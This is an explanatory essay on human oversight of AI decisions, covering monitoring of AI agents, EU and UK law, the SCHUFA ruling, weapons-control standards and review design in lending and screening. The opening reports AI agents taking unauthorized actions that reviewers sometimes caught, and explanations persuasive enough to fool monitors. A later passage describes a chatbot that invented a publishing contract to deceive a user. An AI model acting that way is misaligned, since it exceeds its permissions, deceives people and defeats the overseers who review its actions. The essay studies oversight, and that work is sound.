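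The benefit depends on the person catching what the machines miss. A person who caught only 13.6 per cent of it, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, would reduce the share of actions missed from 5.3 to about 4.5 per cent, hardly better than adding the third machine. People can also share the machines' blind spots, for example when a persuasive false explanation fools both. Still, human reviewers sometimes stop an agent. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that a person rejected an unsanctioned change by one of the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

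The safety argument still depends on future accuracy, since nobody would need this protection from an AI that was certain to keep making good decisions. The argument would no longer hold if researchers could verify an AI's aims as well as its performance on tests. Until then, a more capable AI may call for more caution, because it can do more damage if its aims are wrong.

To provide this protection, people need to be able to shut the system down, and to approve actions that would be hard to undo or would weaken their control, such as deleting backups or changing the AI's own permissions. They don't have to approve everything. A wrong decision on the roofer's loan is serious for him, but it is a very different kind of danger.

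### The sum of many small delegations

Even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, people might lose control of society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden leap in technology or a hostile AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, so nobody ever decides on the overall result.

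A bank, for example, could hand loan decisions to AI because it makes fewer mistakes, then have AI draft the credit policy, which involves too many factors for the board to follow. The regulator could use AI to supervise the banks, and customers could use AI agents to apply. Each step would save money or reduce errors, but in the end no one would understand why some towns get credit and others don't. If this is a real danger, people have a reason to keep authority over important institutions even where handing a particular task to AI would improve results.

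*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because voters and governments may notice the loss and restrict AI, or companies may find that customers insist on dealing with people. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how the loss could happen, but it would be hard to show that the loss has begun, since each step looks like an ordinary business decision.

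Anyone worried about disempowerment also has to say which people should have more influence. Requiring a loan officer's signature, for example, gives the bank's customers no influence. Several experts in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* doubt that "human control" describes the present. The forecaster Paul Saffo says that AI systems will always work for someone, and that this will be their owner rather than the user. Marcus Foth thinks that, given the state of the planet, it would be good if the people now in control no longer were.

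Better machines would strengthen this reason by giving institutions more grounds to do without people. It calls for control above the level of individual systems, through the regulation and international coordination that the paper recommends. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, Tasioulas suggests that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for humans, even if each society can choose which ones. Huq is more doubtful that individual rights offer protection, because scattered individuals rarely use them in ways that shift power away from large organisations.

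### Authority in name only

Most of these arguments assume that the person in charge really can decide. Vos doubts that this will last. He describes a French administrative judge's warning that officials could comply with a rule against automated decisions by signing a machine-prepared list of hundreds of decisions. In court, too, if AI writes a judgment in minutes and a judge needs days or weeks to check it, the parties may not want to pay or wait for the check. Vos concludes that the human may have no real choice but to accept the machine's answer.

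Nevada's plan shows how procedure can add to the pressure. A referee who agrees with the AI's draft signs and issues it, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation may help improve the system, but it also makes agreeing the easier option for someone with 90 cases to finish.

Machines make some decisions too fast for anyone to approve. In 2017 the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy told Conn that machines already made more than 85 per cent of stock trades, and that people were too slow to control them meaningfully. People have to control such trading by setting limits in advance and keeping the power to halt it. Slowness can sometimes be an advantage, however. Huq allows that armed forces might carry out fewer lethal drone strikes if a person had to approve each one.

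A person with plenty of time may still have little control if the AI has chosen the options. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who contributed to the Pew report, expects many people to have full control over their choice, but only among the options the system offers. He thinks this doesn't have to matter much if they know they can choose something else. A loan officer who sees only "approve" and "decline" might not think of offering the roofer a smaller loan with payments that start in six months.

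*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) extends this concern to the people the decisions affect. "Opting", a term from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, means facing a life-changing and often irreversible choice and making it one's own. The illusion arises when AI makes a path look like someone's own choice while leaving them less able to question it or see alternatives.

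Ji gives the example of a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them for months, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. He later took more than 500 printed pages of the conversation to the company's office to ask for an explanation. A more ordinary example is a student who chooses computer science because AI makes it look like a safe career, just as AI reduces demand for junior programmers.

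Neither example establishes that AI creates a new kind of problem. The guard was the victim of a fabrication, and a careers teacher could have given the student the same advice. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets always influence what people want, but sees AI as different because it can turn a vague hope into a confident plan before the person has had time to test it. This could matter most to people who have no one else to ask and would struggle to recover from a mistake.

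Ji proposes that AI systems should disclose what they can't predict and which values their advice assumes, and should account for how much room for error the user has. Institutions should also help people return to options that bad advice closed off. A human check at the bank would do none of this for the roofer, because the officer may have full control over the decision while the roofer sees only a form and a result.

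Many existing human checks face a serious objection: the person's authority is empty, because they sign off machine decisions without time to examine them. This is no reason to abandon human control where people can still exercise it. It may even be a reason to require human review in fewer cases, so that each gets proper attention.

### Choosing to delegate

People can also use their authority to hand a decision over to a machine. The Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI from 2017, say that "humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Greene interprets this to mean that people don't mind machines making decisions, as long as people have decided which ones. On this view, a patient who asks for the AI's diagnosis because it is more accurate has exercised control, and forcing a human decision on that patient in the name of autonomy would override the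 patient's choice.

More people may make that choice as they get used to AI. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, which supports Huq's position, suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions, may come to demand AI ones. Cascio imagines a society that knows it is not in control and is content with that, because its machines have earned its trust.

The right to delegate one's own decisions to AI does not include a right to delegate other people's. When a bank hands lending decisions to AI, its applicants have not made that choice. A democratic government has a better claim to choose on its citizens' behalf, but a majority that is happy with automated benefits decisions may include few people who depend on benefits. An opt-out or an appeal therefore matters even where most people would never use it.

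People should also be able to change their minds about relying on AI. If the bank closes its lending department, and in ten years nobody there can assess a borrower without the AI, its customers can no longer choose a human decision. To keep that choice open, the bank has to pay some officers to decide loans themselves, even though the AI would decide them better.

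## What laws and military rules require of the human

The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and from December 2027 it will require human oversight of such systems. Banks in the EU will then have to keep officers who can overrule their AI. Data protection law already restricts lending decisions made without human involvement. Governments have written separate rules for weapons or are still arguing about them. The rules differ in what the person has to do, and hardly any require evidence that the person catches mistakes.

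### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the deployer must choose those people. A bank that builds and uses its own lending software is both provider and deployer.

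Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must make it possible for overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
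5. intervene while it is running, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that work.

These duties cover most of what the loan officer needs to rescue the roofer's application, but the main omission is time. "Support" might include a manageable caseload, but neither article sets a minimum, so an officer with two minutes per case could have all five abilities and too little time to use them. The duty on automation bias is also weak, because it only requires that overseers can stay aware of the bias. The doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI were presumably aware of it, yet planted errors still misled them.

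Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Overseers must be able to override the system, but they can do this while monitoring it "on the loop". Article 14 would therefore not stop a bank from sending out its AI's loan decisions immediately and having officers watch for problems.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover one-to-one checks, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph.

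Suppose cameras compare 50,000 visitors with a list of banned people and wrongly match one in 1,000, producing 50 false matches. If a guard wrongly confirms 20 per cent of them, staff will turn away ten innocent visitors. If a second guard with the same error rate must also agree, and the two make unrelated mistakes, staff will turn away only two. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a close resemblance may fool both guards. Requiring two guards to agree also means missing more genuine matches. If each guard recognises 90 per cent of them, both will confirm only 81 per cent.

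Police, border, migration and asylum authorities don't have to follow the two-person rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exemption can therefore apply where a false match might lead to arrest or deportation.

### When the duty applies

The human oversight requirement was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed it a few weeks beforehand. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the final dates and attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities.

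| High-risk system | Original start | Start under the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as lending, recruitment and biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use when these dates arrive are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A bank that installs lending software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone would not have to meet Article 14. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

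The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support it, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement that high-risk systems have competent overseers remains.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the deployer must choose the person who oversees the system, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has also published a practical guide to Article 14. Some people in business still don't know what the law will require of them. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, exaggerates in complaining that nobody has said who the human is or how anyone will enforce the requirement. But a regulator can check a job title and a training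 certificate much more easily than it can check whether someone is paying attention.

McClune also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Similarly, a person whom a bank assigns to oversee its AI may use another AI to check it, without the bank knowing.

### Decisions made "solely" by machine

The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the law's introduction is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The law firm Bristows, in its commentary *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, interprets the right as a prohibition in principle. On that reading, the bank has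 to comply even if the applicant has never heard of the right.

The bank may make an exception and let the AI decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant give their side, contest the decision and have a person intervene. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording the article so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

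Article 22 gives the bank two ways to involve people. If an officer takes a real part in every decision, the decision isn't solely automated and the article doesn't apply. If the AI decides alone under one of the article's exceptions, the officer deals only with applicants who object. This gives the bank a legal incentive for "humanwashing", or having an officer sign decisions without looking at them. That could leave the roofer worse off than having no officer at all, because he might lose the right to demand a human review and gain nothing in return.

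Europe's data protection authorities tried to close the loophole with guidelines they adopted in 2018. A company can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. The person's involvement has to be more than a token gesture. They need the authority and competence to change the decision, and they must consider all the relevant data. For the roofer, that should mean an officer looks at his bank statements as well as the AI's summary.

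### When a score is already the decision

In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered whether a credit score could itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

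The German court that referred the case pointed out that SCHUFA's defence exposed a gap in the law. Someone subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain it because SCHUFA hadn't disclosed how it calculated the score.

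The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes this condition as giving the score a determining role in granting credit. The ruling relied on the German court's factual finding that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

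Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff followed the scores almost every time. That is a fair warning to anyone who relies on a human sign-off, but the ruling doesn't make all human review legally worthless. The Court considered whether a score was decisive, not how carefully any particular loan officer had worked.

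As with the permission requests in Claude Code, a high rate of agreement does not prove that a reviewer failed to examine the cases. If an AI recommends 400 refusals and 20 are mistaken, an officer who makes no errors would still confirm 95 per cent of them. To distinguish that officer from one who approves everything, a court would need to know which records each had opened, how long each had spent, and whether any refusals they reversed were the mistaken ones.

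A later ruling made scores easier to challenge. In a 2025 case involving the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, another credit agency, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough. If trade secrets are at stake, the company has to show them to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling would have given OQ a much stronger answer to SCHUFA's refusal.

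### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, in force since February 2026, define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The government can issue regulations that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

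The definition puts into statute what the European guidelines already said about token reviewers. The greater change is that a British bank can now generally let its AI decide loans alone, without needing one of the EU's three exceptions. In return, the bank has to tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it, so human involvement now largely comes after the decision.

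Stricter rules still apply if a significant decision depends even partly on sensitive information, such as health data. The AI may then decide alone only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides the basis and there is also a substantial public interest. An AI that uses only the roofer's income could therefore refuse him without an officer. The bank may need his consent, or an officer who takes a real part in the decision, if the AI also considers his injury, even though doing so might save his application.

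The test requires meaningful human involvement but not an accurate decision, so it protects a loan applicant's interest in having a person consider the application better than their interest in getting the loan.

### Meaningful human control of weapons

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The debate about weapons has its own standard, "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase in 2013. The group objected both to machines that apply force with no human control and to people who press a "fire" button simply because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation.

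In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define "meaningful human control" precisely. They set two conditions, neither of which requires a person to approve every shot. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people in charge. If a commander would not want to fire on an aircraft carrying civilians, the weapon must not fire on one. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or operates the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

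In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces use them, along with effective human supervision. A ship's commander can foresee most of what a weapon might hit if it attacks incoming missiles around the ship for ten minutes, but not much if it searches a city for a week.

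A person who approves each attack may still have little control. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the system classified the jet as an enemy missile. The crew had formal authority to hold fire but only about a minute to decide, which left them hardly any time to find out that the system was wrong.

Volume can have the same effect as speed. In 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as targets. The report relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described spending 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It said that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined targets independently. If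 the officers' account is right, a person was in the loop for every target, but 20 seconds is too short for meaningful control.

### America's standard of appropriate judgement

The United States has avoided the word "control". Its main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

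The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often say it does. American diplomats explained at the UN in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement doesn't have to mean manual control. A commander may exercise it by deciding where, when and why to activate a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

The directive also requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces use it. Some systems don't need this approval, such as operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks.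 The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the review if there is an urgent military need.

This standard has some advantages over an approval button. A crew that faces 40 incoming missiles can't assess each one, so judgement before the battle may be the only kind available, and testing could prevent an error like the one that killed the Tornado's crew. The word "appropriate" is a weakness, because the department that wants to use a weapon also decides how much human judgement is appropriate for it. A later administration can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

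The rule for nuclear weapons is clearer, though informal. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Their statement includes no means of verification, but it covers only one extremely rare decision, so neither government loses much speed by leaving that decision to a person.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a legally binding treaty by the end of 2026.

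The experts' draft describes a weapon that can identify or select a target and attack it without an operator intervening in those tasks. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which joins "judgement", the word America prefers, with "control", the campaigners' word. The phrase doesn't settle what the human must do, so a state can accept it whether it wants an operator to approve each attack or considers a commander's decision to launch the weapon sufficient.

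The treaty's members work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In November 2025, most countries, 156 in all, voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the experts to finish their work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. A group of willing countries could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as happened with landmines, but it would not bind the states that stayed out, including some of the most likely users of autonomous weapons.

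Existing law applies to these weapons even without a new treaty. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. The remaining dispute is over whether those duties already require a particular kind of human control.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the American government and the AI company Anthropic disputed who sets the limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from defence work.

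Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that such weapons might one day prove important for national defence, but that current AI models weren't dependable enough to run them. This objection would no longer apply if the models became good enough, so it is not a claim that only a person may ever decide to kill.

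The government held that the armed forces should be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose. There is a reasonable democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But limiting use to lawful purposes does little to ensure human control when the law doesn't require it. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, and the part it published rules out using its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require such control in every case, that promise may still allow a good deal of independent use.

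Courts have ruled differently on the government's treatment of Anthropic. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

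Neither decision specifies how much human judgement a weapon needs. But the appeals ruling makes it riskier for a supplier to insist on more than the Pentagon wants, so in practice the American standard depends even more on the Pentagon's own policy.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence shows people do badly.

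He thinks the rules also make flawed systems easier to adopt. If critics object that a risk score is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can reply that the score is only advice and that an official will make the decision. That reply greatly weakens the objection, although nobody has corrected the score or shown that officials notice its errors. If something goes wrong later, the agency can blame the official, who becomes a moral crumple zone.

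In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, even though its maker kept the method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed such scores in sentencing, provided that they don't determine the sentence and that judges receive written warnings about the tool's limits. The court had no evidence that a warning enables a judge to correct a score whose calculation is secret.

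Green's argument draws partly on experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, a computer scientist at Harvard. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), people recruited online read short profiles of real defendants and predicted whether each would fail to return to court or be arrested again if released. Some also saw an algorithm's risk score. The score improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate their own predictions or the algorithm's had been. The same kind of advice also raised their estimates of risk more for black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

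The pair extended the work to lending in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Participants predicted whether borrowers would repay loans and saw the score presented in one of several ways, such as with an explanation or after making their own prediction. Some versions worked better than others, but people who saw the score were still less accurate than the score alone.

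*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) reports a third experiment, which tested decisions as well as predictions and whose results are harder to dismiss. In it, 2,140 people decided whether to release defendants or to grant government loans for home improvements. Both decisions require weighing risk against other interests, such as a defendant's liberty or a family's need for a safe house. Seeing a score made people's predictions more accurate, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the loan task they became more cautious, which reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent. In the bail task they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, and the racial gap in detention grew by 1.9 per cent.

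If loan officers behave the same way, the AI could change the bank's lending policy without anyone deciding to. Each officer would still have full authority, and every decision might look reasonable.

The participants in all three studies were members of the public who had no training in law or lending and weren't deciding the cases of real defendants or borrowers. Judges and loan officers have more knowledge and more at stake. In Kentucky, judges gradually returned to their old habits after they began receiving risk scores, so a score's influence may also fade with time. The experiments are good evidence against assuming that human involvement will correct an algorithm, but they don't give a reliable estimate of trained officials' performance.

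Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies that want to use algorithms. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all. If it relied on human oversight, it would need evidence that people can provide it. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green argues that adding a human check should not by itself make an otherwise unacceptable system acceptable.

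### What defenders can reply

One reply is that Green judges reviewers mainly by whether they correct errors, while the law may require them for other reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists nine roles for a person, including giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects, taking responsibility, keeping things running when the machine fails, and deliberately slowing a process down. A benefits official who can't improve on an algorithm's accuracy might still do some of these well.

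This is a partial defence, because the same paper criticises lawmakers who add a person without deciding what that person is for. The roles can also conflict. An officer meant to slow down lending needs a small caseload, while one meant to keep the system running needs to work quickly. Someone present only to take the blame may only need to sign, which is Green's complaint.

Another reply is that human oversight is meant to work alongside other safeguards. Article 14 of the AI Act aims it particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include managing risk and testing accuracy. Public bodies and lenders will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe how people will oversee it. This is a step towards Green's proposal, but the law doesn't require proof that the oversight works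 or a vote on the assessment.

Legal rules about human involvement can also give people grounds to challenge a decision. OQ, who was refused a loan, could contest the secrecy of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA because the GDPR treats solely automated decisions differently from others. The Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides whether to grant the loan. Without these rules, companies would have less reason to present automated decisions as human ones, but applicants would lose a legal argument that sometimes succeeds.

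Green's test could delay useful tools. For one like Flint's pipe finder, each month spent on the justification would leave some households waiting longer for a repair. An agency could also use the test to argue against human oversight, by showing that its algorithm makes fewer errors alone than with officials and asking for permission to remove the officials. Green could refuse on grounds other than accuracy, but the agency could then fairly use the same grounds to defend an oversight rule that doesn't improve accuracy.

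His demand for evidence is still the strongest part of the proposal. Each organisation would have to test its own reviewers, so the demand doesn't depend on whether people in general are good at oversight. Defenders of human oversight who think trained officials would do better than Green and Chen's volunteers should have no reason to oppose such tests.

### Doubts among financial regulators

Some regulators now share part of Green's scepticism. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, doubted that human checks of individual outputs are an adequate safeguard. They thought it more important for firms to retain responsibility for the whole process.

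Firms had already told the Bank of England that their usual controls were under strain as AI agents and text-generating systems moved into core operations, according to a February report, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026). Financial companies would save money if they had to employ fewer reviewers, so their word alone is weak evidence. Their claim is more credible when officials responsible for financial stability reach a similar view.

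Neither article reports an experiment on bank staff, but the officials' position fits the evidence on approval fatigue and on faults that show up only across many cases. It also makes senior managers the people who matter most. Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026) describes 12 "sound practices" that the FSB put out for consultation in June, and they address senior managers rather than loan officers. British law already makes senior managers at banks personally responsible for their areas, and regulators can fine those who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. If the AI refused nearly every self-employed applicant, the head of lending would be better placed than any loan officer to notice and would have more power to fix it.

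Making a person responsible for the process doesn't satisfy every law about decisions. If a French bank stopped reviewing individual loans and relied on senior managers and regular audits, its refusals would become solely automated, and it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. A British bank could make the same change more easily, as long as rejected applicants could still ask for a person to look at their cases.

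## How to arrange a human check that works

Senior managers who are responsible for the whole process must still decide where people should check the AI's work. Suppose a large bank receives 10,000 loan applications a day. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take 500 hours, a full working day for about 63 officers. Officers could instead review only some applications, or audit a sample after the decisions have gone out. The best choice depends on how often the AI is wrong and how well officers can tell its good decisions from its bad ones, and the bank can measure both.

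### Which decisions get a person

Xu and colleagues found that an AI can be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so sending officers only the cases where it is least certain would save time but could miss errors. Communications of the ACM's *Who Determines What Is Relevant?* suggests that people who evaluate search results might step in only when AI judges disagree or are unsure, but then nobody would review the errors that the AI judges share.

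American states face a similar choice with food benefits. From October 2027, states that pay out the wrong amount too often will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses past audit records to simulate three ways of choosing what an experienced reviewer checks before payment. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but doesn't show where the error is. In the second, an AI reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The third combines the two, so reviewers check the flags in the riskiest cases first, then unflagged cases if they have time.

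Under the main assumptions, reviewing by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as the combination, but those assumptions favour the flags. A flag takes five minutes to check and is right 80 per cent of the time, and the reviewer then corrects 80 per cent of the real errors. An hour spent on flags corrects 12 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 7.7 errors. Searching one part of a case without a flag takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so an hour yields at most three successful searches, even if every part contains an error. The combination still cost less under a wide range of other assumptions, but AI's ability to find these errors is largely unproven.

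Flags also can't reveal what the file doesn't contain. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the AI has nothing to compare. If the roofer's records don't mention his injury, neither the AI nor the officer will discover it by reading them, so somebody has to ask him why his income fell.

The Swedish breast screening trial provides evidence from real decisions. An AI scored each scan, and radiologists read the high-risk scans twice and the others once (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). A single reader might miss cancers that would then come to light before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so the reduced reading did not make screening worse by the trial's standard. Screening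 found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing which scans to read twice.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) shows what might happen if nobody read the scans that AI tagged as normal. The study followed 260,739 women in Germany who had at least one radiologist read their scans with AI support. The AI tagged 154,891 of the scans as normal. Radiologists read these too, called back 1,905 of the women for further tests, and found cancer in 20.

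Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan with a normal tag. At that speed, reading all of these scans once takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 women whose cancer a radiologist noticed. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists had skipped these scans, screening would still have found 16.7 per cent more cancers than screening without AI, and called back 15 per cent fewer women. But it would have missed the cancers in those 20 women. A screening programme has to decide whether the time saved and the false alarms avoided justify missing such cancers, just as the bank has to decide which wrong refusals to leave undiscovered.

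### What the reviewer sees, and when

In the German study, radiologists first read each scan with no help except the normal tags. If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI, compared with 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Some of the researchers also work for Vara, which makes the software.

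Making their own judgement first did not protect people in the heart-sound study, where many gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. The German alerts differ in two ways that probably help. They appeared on fewer than one scan in a hundred, and each pointed to something the radiologist could examine directly. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who consulted an AI first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance.

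The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether officers should see the AI's decision before or after making their own. But recording the officer's own decision first also lets the bank see how often officers would have been right without the AI and how often the AI changed their minds. The bank could do this for a sample of applications if doing it for every one took too long.

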